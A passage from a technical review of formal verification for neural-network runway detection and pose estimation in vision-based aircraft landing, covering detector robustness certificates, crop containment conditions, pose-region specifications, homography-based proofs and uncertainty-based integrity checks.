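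They tested a YOLOv3 network with 8.7 million parameters and an SSD network, another fast detector design, with 11.3 million. Both looked for a single runway in LARD images of 128 × 128 pixels. For each network they chose 50 images on which it was correct:

| Network | Disturbance | Certified at size 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| SSD | Contrast | 42 | 30 | 14 |
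| YOLOv3 | Brightness | 50 | 42 | 40 |
| YOLOv3 | Contrast | 50 | 43 | 40 |
| YOLOv3 | Horizontal motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Nearly all the remaining cases are real failures rather than undecided ones. In one failure, a disturbance reduced the IoU of a YOLOv3 network from 0.89 to 0.11.

These disturbances are much larger than those in the Reykjavík tests, but each changes the whole image according to a single number. Brückner and colleagues report no results for white noise, which is much harder to verify. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling to make the networks easier to analyse. On 64 × 64 images, this barely affected accuracy but cut the average verification time for a brightness change of 0.1 from 970 seconds to 20. A designer who expects to need a proof should therefore choose layers with verification in mind before training the network.

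The new IoU bounds were over 50% tighter than those from the 16-box method, but verification took about as long, because each calculation took longer and the tool could also make progress by splitting. For SSD with a brightness change of 0.05, verification took an average of 405 seconds with the new bounds and 390 with the old.

The annual verification competition also includes a YOLO benchmark, but it requires much less of the network. In the 2025 version, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the network takes 52 × 52 images and proposes 845 boxes, and the property holds if at least one of them still predicts the object with a sufficient score. This can be true even if the software selects a different box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again used a YOLOv2 model with most of its network replaced by a much smaller one.

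### When one box suppresses another

Detectors often propose several boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, removes others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It can remove a well-placed box if a badly placed one overlaps it and scores higher.

Brückner and colleagues leave suppression with several objects to future work. When there is only one runway, they argue, keeping just the top-scoring box gives a correct result whenever the full procedure does. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, analyse the step itself. They look for a box that meets two conditions for every output in a computed range:

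- It has the right class, a sufficient score and a sufficient IoU with the true box.
- No box that could suppress it has an insufficient IoU with the true box.

If such a box exists, the final output always contains an acceptable detection. Either the box survives, or an acceptable box has replaced it.

The method works with full-size networks up to YOLO11 because it estimates the output range from random samples. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation would need over 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a 640 × 640 image. With 37,000 samples, they can state with 98% confidence that at most 2% of disturbances drawn from a chosen distribution make the object disappear. This does not guarantee robustness "for all x in X", and random noise rarely resembles the most harmful disturbance. A 2% failure rate per image would also be far too high for a landing. The tests used everyday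 photographs rather than runway images.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li et al., 2024) also uses sampling, but it changes the detector by running it on many noisy copies of the input and taking the median of each box coordinate. If a disturbance changes the input by half the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original samples. *COMMIT* calculates a lower bound on the IoU from these intervals and certifies the detection score separately. The method was tested on cars seen by a camera and a laser scanner. The guarantee applies only to the system with added noise, which has to run the network many times for each image.

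### What the crop must contain

A box that covers half the runway and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that covers the whole runway and has twice its area. If the software crops the image at the edges of the box, the first crop loses two of the runway's corners, while the second keeps all four. No IoU threshold below 1 guarantees that the crop contains the whole runway, because a box can cut off a thin strip of runway and still pass.

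*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* counts a detection as robust only if its IoU reaches the threshold and the predicted box also contains the entire true box. A YOLOv5 network scored 96.88 out of 100 on ordinary average precision, but 0.77 when each predicted box also had to contain the true box.

A good detector can get this low score, because training rewards a box that matches the true one, so each edge should fall slightly inside about as often as slightly outside. If the errors in the four edges were independent, only one box in 16 would contain the runway. The usual solution is to enlarge the predicted box so that it contains the runway.

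Daedalean makes the crop three times the size of the box. If that means three times as wide and three times as high, an IoU of at least 0.5 turns out to be enough. When two boxes have an IoU of at least t, their horizontal overlap, measured as shared width divided by combined width, is also at least t. In the worst case for containment, the predicted box ends at one side of the runway and covers only a fraction t of its width. The missing part is then (1 − t)/t times as wide as the box, so the crop has to extend that far beyond the box on each side. The same applies vertically, and the crop must be

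(2 − t) / t

times as wide and as high as the box. For t = 0.5 this is exactly 3. For t = 0.75 it is 1.67, and for t = 0.9 it is 1.22.

Cohen and colleagues do not specify which IoU threshold a landing system should require. For containment, the threshold follows from how much the software enlarges the box. A tighter crop gives more detail but requires a detector with a higher proven IoU.

An IoU threshold of t also limits the size of the crop, because the predicted box can be at most 1/t times as wide or as high as the true one. At a threshold of 0.5, the box can be twice as high. After resizing, each crop pixel then covers twice as much of the original image vertically, so the same vertical keypoint error in crop pixels is twice as large in the original image.

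### Containment as linear conditions

A designer can also state these requirements directly and leave out the IoU. Let l and r be the left and right edges of the predicted box, and L and R those of the true one. The software adds m box widths on each side, so m = 1 for Daedalean's crop. Let g be the amount of image that must remain visible beyond the runway, and S the largest acceptable box width. The conditions are

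l − m(r − l) ≤ L − g

r + m(r − l) ≥ R + g

r − l ≤ S

and three more of the same form for the top and bottom. All six are linear in the edge positions because m, g and S are fixed numbers. A tool that can verify a keypoint network with coordinate outputs can also verify these.

In the running example, with the aircraft 2,000 metres out, the true box is 45 pixels wide and 67 high. Suppose at least 5 pixels of image must remain beyond the runway on every side, and one pixel of the 128 × 128 crop may cover at most 2 original pixels. The second requirement limits the box to 85 pixels in each direction. The conditions then allow the following errors:

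| Edges | Allowed error if every edge can be wrong at once | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 13 px | Containment |
| Top and bottom | 9 px | Size |

An IoU threshold of 0.5 would allow errors of 7.8 pixels on all four edges. The direct conditions are looser here, and the designer can also use them to see what to change. More enlargement would relax the limit for the left and right edges, and a crop with more pixels would relax the limit for the top and bottom.

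These conditions also suit anchor-based detectors. If c is the horizontal centre of the box and w its width, the crop's left edge is at c − (m + ½)w. This edge is furthest right when c is as large as possible and w is as small as possible. Each condition therefore has a single worst case, so the tool doesn't need to compare 169 boxes.

The margin can also be computed from data, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* does with conformal prediction. The method measures how far the true runway extends beyond each predicted edge on a set of calibration images. It then sets a margin for each edge, allowing each one at most a quarter of the total permitted failure rate so that all four margins together meet the target.

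For a permitted failure rate of 30%, the margins added to YOLOv5's boxes averaged 8.8 pixels per side, on boxes nearly 200 pixels across. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 77% of test images, and the score that requires containment rose from 0.77 to 56.86. Ordinary average precision fell from 96.88 to 92.67. With margins set as a percentage of the box's size instead of a fixed number of pixels, ordinary average precision fell only to 96.17, probably because a fixed margin is large compared with a distant runway.

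These margins are much smaller than Daedalean's, which add a whole box width on each side, so the runway is much sharper in the crop. But at this setting, nearly one runway in four is cut off. A lower failure rate requires larger margins. A conformal guarantee also doesn't cover the worst image in an input set.

### Missed runways and wrong candidates

If no box scores high enough, there is no l or r to check. Liu and colleagues give a missing box an IoU of 0, so it always counts as a failure. For landing it is more useful to make two separate statements:

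- For every x in X, the software outputs either no box or an acceptable one.
- For every x in X, the software outputs a box.

Violating the first requirement can lead to wrong guidance, and violating the second can lead to lost guidance. The first is easier to prove because the tool can ignore every box whose score can't reach the threshold. Brückner and colleagues' tool certifies an image only if both requirements hold. A designer who needs only the first could relax the tool's condition on the lowest possible score.

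A box can also fit a runway perfectly when it is the wrong runway. About 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with two or more runways, according to Bougacha and colleagues. In their dataset, a runway counts as a valid target if the aircraft is inside its approach cone, which extends 3 degrees to each side. At 6 kilometres, the cone reaches 314 metres to each side, so the cones of two parallel runways overlap there if the runways are less than about 630 metres apart. An aircraft between them can be on a valid approach to both, and the image doesn't show which one the pilot has chosen.

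The specification must therefore name the target runway and include the rule that selects a box. If the software picks the box with the highest score, every box that could score highest must be acceptable for the target runway. Daedalean's system tracks the runway that the pilot picked, so its specification must cover every box that the tracker could link to that runway. Which boxes those are also depends on earlier images.

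With an IoU of 0.5 and Daedalean's enlargement, the crop can extend up to three runway widths beyond the runway's true edge. For a 45-metre runway that is 135 metres, which may be enough to include a parallel taxiway. The keypoint network could then put its corners on the taxiway, even though the detector has met its specification. The size limit S reduces this risk. The training and verification images for the keypoint network should also include such crops.

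### Why the smaller noise limit isn't enough

Cohen and colleagues suggest combining their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues, who verified Boeing's keypoint network. Cohen's detector passed on all images with white noise of up to 0.0002, and the keypoint network with noise of up to 10⁻⁸. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the two stages together can tolerate the smaller amount. They call this combination naive, and it is unsound.

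The keypoint proof covers small changes to the pixels of one fixed image, but the disturbance also moves the box, which shifts and rescales the whole crop. Suppose noise of 0.0004 can move an edge of the box by 1 pixel, which is roughly what the certificates allow for the smallest runways, and the movement is proportional to the noise. Noise of 10⁻⁸ then moves the edge by 0.000025 pixels. Where white paint meets dark asphalt, neighbouring pixels can differ by 0.5, so this shift changes a pixel of the crop by about 0.00001, over 1,000 times as much as the keypoint proof covers. If the software rounds the box to whole pixels, the crop usually stays in place but occasionally jumps by a whole pixel.

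The figures also come from different systems. The detector was trained on LARD images and had to reach an IoU of 0.5, while Boeing's network processes Boeing's own images and must not move any keypoint. Neither result shows how Boeing's network would perform on crops from this detector.

The percentages don't combine this way either. For brightness, Cohen and colleagues list one level for each stage, at which that stage passes on 80% of its images. They give 80% for the two stages together at the smaller level. Even if both stages had been tested on the same images, they could have failed on different ones, and then only 60% of the images would pass both stages.

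### A chain that holds

A sound argument has to pass the detector's whole range of boxes on to the keypoint stage:

1. Choose the input set X of full camera images.
2. Prove that for every image in X, every box the software could select lies in a set B, and that every box in B meets the containment and size conditions.
3. Form the set Y of all crops that result from combining any image in X with any box in B, including the enlargement and resizing.
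4. Prove that for every crop in Y, the keypoints are within tolerance of their true positions after conversion back to the coordinates of the full image.
5. Convert the keypoint tolerance into a bound on the pose.

Step 3 includes combinations that can't occur, since a given image produces only one box. This makes the argument conservative but keeps it sound.

In step 4, the network's own output on the seed crop is the wrong reference value. Suppose the box moves 5 pixels to the right and the software resizes the crop from 135 pixels wide to 128. The runway corners then move 4.7 pixels to the left in the resized crop, and a correct network's output moves with them. A specification that forbids this movement would reject the correct network and accept one whose output stayed still, even though that output would be wrong by 5 pixels in the full image. Measuring every error in the full image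 avoids this problem and also accounts for crops of different sizes.

Y is difficult for verification tools because a small change in the box affects every pixel of the crop. If the software rounds the box edges to whole pixels, the number of possible boxes is finite. For example, if each edge can vary by 5 pixels in either direction, there are 11 positions per edge and 14,641 possible boxes. Each box fixes the crop, so an ordinary robustness proof can cover the pixel disturbance for that box. At 12 seconds per proof, checking every box would take about 49 hours for one seed image.

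A coarser grid takes much less time. If the software moves each edge outwards to the next multiple of 4 pixels, an edge has at most four possible positions, so there are at most 256 boxes, which would take 51 minutes. Rounding outwards can't break containment, but it can make the box up to 8 pixels wider and taller. In the running example, the height could reach 67 + 10 + 8 = 85 pixels, which just meets the size limit.

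If the containment guarantee is statistical, its failure rate has to be added to that of the keypoint stage. With a 30% failure rate for the box and 1% for the keypoints, the combined guarantee is 69%. The keypoint failure rate must also be measured on crops that the detector produced, because crops around the true box don't include the effect of a misplaced box.

With a network that outputs both the box and the corners, like the one Theau and Ducoffe use, steps 2 to 4 become a single proof. The box then no longer determines the input used to locate the corners, and the specification uses it only to select the right detection. But such a network has to process the whole camera image at a resolution high enough to locate the corners, and current tools can't provide worst-case proofs for networks of that size.

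## Specifying accuracy over a range of aircraft positions

Each keypoint and box proof described so far covers disturbed versions of one photograph, taken from one position. An airliner at 70 metres a second moves about 12 metres between camera images, so it is almost never exactly at a position that a proof covers.

A wider specification covers a whole region of poses. Let Ξ be the region and r(ξ) the true output at pose ξ:

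for every ξ in Ξ and every image x that the camera could take from ξ: f(x) − r(ξ) lies in T(ξ).

This is the conformance condition of a perception contract, applied to one network. The reference value varies with the input, whereas the earlier form used one fixed number for the whole input set.

In the running example, the near corners move by 1 pixel for every metre the aircraft moves sideways. If Ξ contains all positions within 5 metres of the centreline, the corners' true columns vary by up to 5 pixels either side of their centreline values. The tolerance for each corner was 1.4 pixels from the network's own output on the seed image, or 2.5 pixels from the true position. As with a shifting crop, a specification that fixed the reference at its centreline value would reject a perfect network with either tolerance, and would accept a network that always reported the centreline value.

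### Dividing the region into cells

One remedy is to divide the region into cells so small that the true column hardly changes within each. In a cell 1.4 metres wide, the true column stays within 0.7 pixels of its value at the cell's centre, and eight such cells cover the 10 metres. Each cell then needs an ordinary proof with a fixed reference. Because the true column can differ from that reference by 0.7 pixels, the proof must use a tolerance of 1.8 pixels instead of 2.5. A perfect network's output also varies by 0.7 pixels, which leaves 1.1 pixels for errors. If the original tolerance were 1.4 pixels, there would be no room for error.

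If all six pose axes need eight cells each, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 cells, which would take 36 days to verify at 12 seconds per proof. This estimate is optimistic because turning the camera by 1 degree moves the runway by 35 pixels, so eight cells would cover a heading range of only 0.32 degrees. Movements along different axes also add up, so the cells would have to be narrower still.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, were the first to verify a network in this wider sense. Their simulated camera looks along a road, and the network estimates its sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32 × 32 image. For each cell, they compute the range [l, u] of the true value and the range of values that each pixel can take. A solver then finds the range [l′, u′] of the network's output, and the error in the cell is at most

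max(u′ − l, u − l′)

The offset could vary by about 2 metres to each side and the angle by 60 degrees. Dividing these two axes finely took 960,000 cells, and the calculation ran for about 15 hours on 40 processors. Using coarser cells eventually slowed the calculation, because each cell became much harder to solve. The calculation bounded the error at 63 centimetres and 7.1 degrees across the whole region, and the offset error at 13 centimetres in 99% of it. Testing found actual offset errors of up to 46 centimetres, so the bound was fairly tight and the network itself caused most of the error. Dividing six axes as finely would give nearly 10¹⁸ cells.

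### Bounding the difference directly

Yang and Rinard point out that their formula gives even a perfect network a nonzero error. A perfect network's outputs span the same range as the true values, and the formula returns the width of that range, u − l. This happens because the formula compares the highest output in the cell with the lowest true value in the cell, although no single pose produces both.

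The alternative is to treat the difference f(x) − r(ξ) as one quantity and bound that. Suppose the true column of a runway corner is 1000 − y when the aircraft is y metres off the centreline, and a tool proves that for all y within ±5 the network's output lies within 0.3 pixels of 1000 − 0.95y. Comparing separate ranges gives an error bound of 10.05 pixels. Subtracting first gives

|0.05y| + 0.3 ≤ 0.55 pixels

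without any division into cells. The movement that the output and the truth share has cancelled.

This needs a tool that expresses its bounds in terms of the pose. Many verification tools already compute linear bounds in terms of their input, so the pose has to become the input. That requires a mathematical link from the pose to the pixels, which is missing. The true value is easier to handle, because the projection formula gives it exactly and it is nearly linear over moderate distances. In the example, approximating the runway's apparent width with a straight line over ±50 metres of distance introduces an error of only 0.03 pixels.

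### From camera motion to pixels

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, get this link from the flatness of the runway. When a camera moves, every point of a flat surface moves in the image according to a single 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

R and t are now the rotation and shift of the camera between the two views, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the camera's distance from the surface. K still holds the focal length and image centre. To predict a pixel of the new view, the method applies the inverse of H to find the matching point in the photograph, then interpolates between the pixels around that point.

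Each pixel value is then a known but very uneven function of the camera motion. Durand and colleagues enclose it between linear bounds in three steps:

1. Divide the range of motion in two, calculate the pixel value at sample points, and fit a line below the samples and another above them in each half.
2. Use a limit on how fast the pixel value can change to find the most that the true curve could cross either line between samples.
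3. Move the lines outwards by that amount, which makes them sound.

An extended version of Venus, the tool that earlier verified Boeing's keypoint network, takes the bounds as input. The bounds describe far fewer images than separate ranges for each pixel would, because all the pixels depend on the same camera motion.

They tested standard competition networks on 100 images from each of three datasets, varying one axis at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Venus proved that the label could not change:

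| Camera motion | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Heading, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Venus timed out on 178 of the traffic-sign cases. For the everyday objects, computing the pixel bounds alone took an average of 31 minutes. The share of cases certified also falls quickly as the motion grows. For digits, Venus certified 76% of cases with heading changes of up to 1 degree and none at 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues suggest dividing large motions into smaller ones, which again means splitting the range into cells.

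The runway test in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* used a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. According to the paper's supplement, the classifier is a small ResNet that takes LARD images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. A runway counts as visible if it covers more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covers less than one, and the dataset excludes images in between. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. Venus certified 16% of the images it checked for translations of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

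This test checked only that the label "visible" or "not visible" stays the same, and did not involve keypoints, boxes or pose. The correct label was also constant, because a shift of 10 centimetres doesn't take a runway out of view. The low rates are still surprising, because at 280 metres from the threshold, with a 60-degree field of view, that shift moves points on the ground by at most about 0.06 pixels in an image this small. Durand and colleagues don't report how many of the uncertified cases were real failures.

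A range of 10 centimetres also covers very little of an approach. Covering one straight line from 6,000 to 280 metres would require 57,200 such ranges, and each would need its own photograph or a reliable way to warp a neighbouring one.

The homography also assumes that the scene is flat, so it misplaces anything above the ground when the camera changes position. In the running example, the top of a 15-metre tree beside the threshold should shift by 1 pixel per metre of sideways movement, but the homography shifts it by only 0.88, an error of 0.6 pixels over 5 metres. For pure rotations, the homography is exact even if the scene isn't flat. An earlier method, in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, doesn't assume a flat scene but needs a dense three-dimensional scan of it. Moving the camera also brings scenery into view that was outside the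 photograph. Durand and colleagues fill these areas with black, which can itself cause errors in a network's output. Filling them with mirrored image content raised the verified rate for everyday objects from 34% to 42% for heading changes of up to 2.5 degrees. A landing system that crops its images from a larger one could use the real pixels instead.

The homography suits the wider specification because the matrix that moves the pixels also moves the true corners. Nobody has yet applied it to runway corners. If a corner is at p₀ in the photograph, its true position after the motion is H p₀ divided by its third coordinate. For a network that outputs coordinates, a tool could therefore bound the network's output and the corner's true position in terms of the same motion, then subtract one from the other.

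### Building the camera into the network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera as a neural network whose weights follow from the camera's focal length and resolution, and connects it to the network that flies the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input and returns a steering command, so a verification tool has to search only a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The method doesn't need a photograph, which would fix the weather, the light and the surroundings.

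Projection requires dividing by depth, which a ReLU network can't represent exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry move the division out of the network by describing the aircraft's position in terms of where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image. The network then only has to compute whether an edge line crosses each pixel. This depends on whether certain linear expressions have the same sign, which ReLU units can test exactly because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Each pixel needs 68 units for each edge line. The result is a black-and-white drawing of the two lines.

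They then turn the safety of the whole flight into questions about single cells. Let μ be the most that the command anywhere in a cell may differ from the command at its centre. From the equations of motion, they calculate which cells the aircraft can reach next for a given μ, and check whether any sequence of cells leads to an unsafe state. They raise μ step by step to find the largest value that is still safe. For each cell, a standard tool then has to prove

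|command(ξ) − command(centre)| ≤ μ for every ξ in the cell.

This is an ordinary stability specification whose reference is the network's own output at the centre of the cell. It does not need the ground truth, which changes with the aircraft's position, because the flight analysis evaluates each command by where it takes the aircraft. The tolerance comes from the safety requirement, as it should.

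In the example, however, the requirement was very weak. The aircraft only had to avoid a state 800 metres from the runway and 200 metres up, with its nose raised 57 degrees. The analysis covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The resulting μ was 1.1 radians a second, so the commanded pitch rate could differ by 63 degrees a second within one cell. A requirement based on touchdown would give a much smaller tolerance.

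The model was also small, with 16 × 16 images, a constant speed, a fixed course towards the runway and 4,096 cells. The average proof took 76 seconds, or about 86 hours for all the cells. For Daedalean's 128 × 128 crop, drawing the two edge lines alone would take 2.2 million ReLU units. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that the method is limited by the number of pixels and cannot include image noise.

### Networks with a proved pose error

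The same geometric model can also help design a pose estimator with a guaranteed error limit. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, divide the poces into cells and compute a mask for each cell that contains every pixel the runway could occupy when seen from that cell. In flight, the software applies each mask to the camera image and checks whether the remaining pixels form a pair of lines whose angles and positions fit the cell. The cell that fits must contain the aircraft. A separate neural network estimates the pose, and if its estimate lies outside that cell, the software replaces it with the cell's centre.

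The pose network therefore needs no proof, because the size of the cell limits the error to 4·L·δ. Here δ is the radius of the cell, measured by how far the runway's end points move in the image, and L converts this movement into a change of pose. L is large for a distant runway. In the running example, one pixel of runway width corresponds to 44 metres of distance.

The experiment used a model runway 20 centimetres wide and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The 27 cells covered 20 centimetres of height, 20 centimetres of distance and 11 degrees of pitch, and preparing the masks took about 9 hours. Pose errors are reported for two images, and both were within the limit. The proof requires the lines to match exactly, but the experiment used the cell with the smallest mismatch, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those results.

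Santa Cruz and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the pose and then bound its error over the whole region. They draw the target from every point of a grid of poses, record the network's largest error ε on these images, and add a margin for the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + L₂·√n + ε

Here η is the grid spacing, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, L₂ limits how fast the network's output changes with the image, and n is the number of wrong pixels. The "+ 1" accounts for the change in the true value between grid points. As with separate ranges, the formula adds this change to the change in the output instead of letting them cancel.

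The grid had 5.8 million poses, for runway markings 30 centimetres long seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away. The certified error bound was 2.03 metres and 31 degrees, and the network's worst error on the grid made up 1.96 of the 2.03 metres. The region is so small that always answering with its centre would give a lower maximum error, 1.64 metres and about 20 degrees. The network's median error was much smaller, at 13 centimetres in tests on 10,000 poses. One conventional combination of corner matching and pose calculation had a median error of only 2.3 centimetres, but it found no usable answer for 11% of the poses.

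The proof also has problems. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1, but their images are black and white, and an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel from 0 to 1, so no finite L₁ exists. They set δ to 0 because no two grid poses gave the same image, although poses closer together than the grid spacing can. If their L₂ of 0.40 is in millimetres, flipping all 307,200 pixels would change the estimated position by at most 22 centimetres. But a network with a median error of 13 centimetres over a region 2.8 metres deep must change its output by metres, so L₂ is probably in different units from the bound. With these values, the 2.03 metres is a measured error plus an unproved margin.

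### What survives in a real image

Both estimators depend on assumptions that a real approach can break:

| | Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023 | Santa Cruz and colleagues, 2026 | What a real image may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Nothing else looks like a runway or touches the pixels near it | The target is flat and fully in view, and clutter near it affects few pixels | Parallel runways and taxiways, or a near end that has left the frame |
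| Lighting | Every runway pixel is correct | The number of wrong pixels is limited, with no overall change of light | Low sun, shadows, wet pavement |
| Markings | Two edge lines in known positions | 19 painted shapes of known size | Worn paint, tyre rubber, snow |

Most of the geometry still applies to images from an ordinary camera. The projection formula gives the true position of each corner for every pose, whatever the light, and the masks show where the runway can appear. However, the exact pixel values no longer apply, because both methods need a black-and-white image and another program must decide which pixels in the camera image belong to the runway. If that program is a neural network, someone must prove that it misclassifies few enough pixels, which is again a robustness problem with real images as input.

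Santa Cruz and colleagues averaged ten frames of 100 milliseconds each before converting the result to black and white. If the frames are consecutive, they span one second, in which an airliner moves 70 metres. When clutter gets through a mask, their method may return several poses and guarantees only that one of them is close to the true pose.

A limit on the number of wrong pixels covers errors that cluster in the worst places, as shadows and glare do. But for a distant runway, it makes the error bound very large. Suppose the software marks the runway surface white. In the running example, the runway then covers about 2,200 pixels, and moving the aircraft 85 metres closer changes only about 130 of them. A network that estimates the distance correctly must change its output by 85 metres. In the theorem, the size of the image change is √130, or about 11, so L₂ must be at least 7 metres. A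 single wrong pixel anywhere therefore adds at least 7 metres to the bound.

A separate bound for each axis would help, because sideways movement changes more pixels per metre. But moving from 5 metres left of the centreline to 5 metres right, with the camera turned to keep the near end in place, still changes only about 370 pixels. The sideways constant must therefore be at least half a metre, and 100 wrong pixels use up the whole 5-metre allowance. A proof for one particular disturbance, such as a change of brightness, could give a much tighter bound because it doesn't have to cover wrong pixels in the worst possible places.

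## Specifying reported uncertainty and the rejection of bad estimates

The proofs so far require a network to be accurate on every image in the input set. In thick fog no network can do that, and it doesn't have to, because the pilot can break off the approach if a warning comes in time. A system that outputs an error bound b(x) with each estimate can meet a weaker specification:

for every x in X: |f(x) − r(x)| ≤ b(x), or the system flags the estimate.

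A system that flags every image would satisfy this and be useless. The designer therefore needs a second statement about a smaller set X₀ of ordinary images on which guidance has to work:

for every x in X₀: the system does not flag the estimate.

Violating the first statement can produce a large undetected error, while violating the second produces a needless rejection. A stricter flagging rule reduces undetected errors but causes more rejections, so a specification has to set limits on both.

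Verification tools can handle the first statement if the network outputs the bound directly. Suppose a corner lies at column 400, the network outputs an estimated column u and a bound b, and the software flags any bound above 6 pixels. The network violates the statement if b ≤ 6 and either u − 400 > b or 400 − u > b. These inequalities are all linear in u and b. The proof has to cover both outputs together, because a disturbance that shifts u can also shrink b.

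### Alert limit, protection level and integrity risk

Satellite landing guidance already works this way. The receiver computes a bound on its own error, called the protection level, and guidance becomes unavailable when this bound exceeds an alert limit. The alert limit is the largest error at which guidance may remain in use, and it depends on the operation. The protection level has to hold with a specified probability even if a fault has escaped detection.

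In the earlier landing budget, the vision system could be wrong by up to 9 metres sideways against the true position. With that as the alert limit, these cases can occur:

| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 6 m | Usable estimate |
| 7 m | 6 m | Wrong bound, tolerable error |
| 12 m | 6 m | Undetected large error |
| 3 m | 14 m | Needless rejection |
| 12 m | 14 m | Justified rejection |

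Integrity risk is the probability of the event in the third row. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) defines it for a whole operation, such as one approach. The event occurs when the guidance is declared available, the error exceeds the alert limit, and the user gets no effective warning within a permitted delay, the time to alert.

### Keypoints with a predicted spread

Valentin and colleagues built a runway network that reports its own uncertainty. It reads the four corners with soft-argmax, and one additional linear layer outputs a spread σ for each coordinate. They treat the error e in each coordinate as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the training loss for one coordinate is then

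e² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the error is 3 pixels, a reported spread of 1 pixel costs 4.5, a spread of 3 costs 1.6 and a spread of 10 costs 2.3. The loss is lowest when the spread matches the size of the error, so training penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. (The formula that Valentin and colleagues print counts the logarithm twice, which would make the spreads about 30% too small if their code did the same. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* gives the correct form.)

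The three networks were trained on 10,093 images from the first LARD dataset and validated on 1,261, all cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Their average errors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with soft-argmax, and from 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with an ordinary fully connected output layer instead. The soft-argmax versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

Spreads are calibrated if, for example, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values do contain 90% of them. They also have to be small where the network is accurate, since a network that reported the same large spread for every image could be calibrated. The smallest network's spreads were typically about 1 pixel and nearly calibrated, and Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use. But the team split the images at random, so pictures of one runway can be in both the training and validation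 sets, and the spreads may be less reliable at a new airport.

To carry the spreads over to the pose, let H be the matrix of derivatives of the corner coordinates with respect to the pose, and Σ the matrix with the squared spreads on its diagonal. The covariance of the pose estimate is approximately

(Hᵀ Σ⁻¹ H)⁻¹

In the running example (2,000 metres out, with a 2,000-pixel focal length), spreads of 1 pixel give a standard deviation of 3.9 metres sideways, or 0.65 metres if other sensors supply the orientation exactly. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* found that the position uncertainty was less well calibrated than the corner uncertainty. It attributes this to the linear approximation, which is poor when the runway is small in the image, and to small errors in the camera's parameters, which the formula treats as exact.

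### A consistency check borrowed from satellite receivers

A network can report a small spread and still be badly wrong, especially on images unlike its training data. Valentin and colleagues therefore add a check that doesn't rely on the network's confidence alone. They adapted it from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite receiver uses more satellites than it needs and tests whether their signals are consistent.

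For a runway, the software solves PnP with each corner weighted by its spread, then projects the known corners back into the image from the estimated pose. The gaps between these projections and the detected corners are the residuals. The software divides each residual by its spread, squares it and adds up the results. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, because four corners supply eight numbers and the pose uses up six. A sum above 13.8 then occurs once in 1,000 fault-free images, and the software can reject anything larger. (The printed algorithm compares a probability density with the threshold instead, and as written it would reject the estimates that fit best. The accompanying text describes the usual test.)

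The check depends on accurate spreads. If they are all too small by a factor of 1.2, the sum grows by a factor of 1.44 and false alarms rise from 1 to about 8 in 1,000. If they are too large, the sum shrinks and more faults pass. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this in one part of the paper, but elsewhere they prefer spreads that are slightly too large, saying that this keeps the check sensitive.

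A test of the check simulated a mistake that the network had made on one image, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

### What the check catches in the runway example

The two spare numbers amount to two conditions on the image. Both ends of the runway must tilt by the same angle, and their widths must be consistent with the same distance. Any small corner errors that still meet both conditions fit some pose exactly.

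The table shows the length of the residual when every spread is 1 pixel and there is no other noise. If PnP estimates the orientation, the check raises an alarm when this length exceeds 3.7. If other sensors supply the orientation, there are five spare numbers and the threshold is 4.5.

| Corner errors | Residual, orientation estimated | Sideways error | Residual, orientation supplied | Sideways error |
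|---|---|---|---|---|
| One far corner 6 px sideways | 4.2 (alarm) | 5.4 m | 5.7 (alarm) | 1.1 m |
| One near corner 6 px sideways | 0.8 | 5.4 m | 3.7 | 2.5 m |
| All corners 3 px right | 0 | 0 m | 2.2 | 3.6 m |
| Near corners 3 px right, far corners 3 px left | 0 | 10.8 m | 5.6 (alarm) | 1.4 m |

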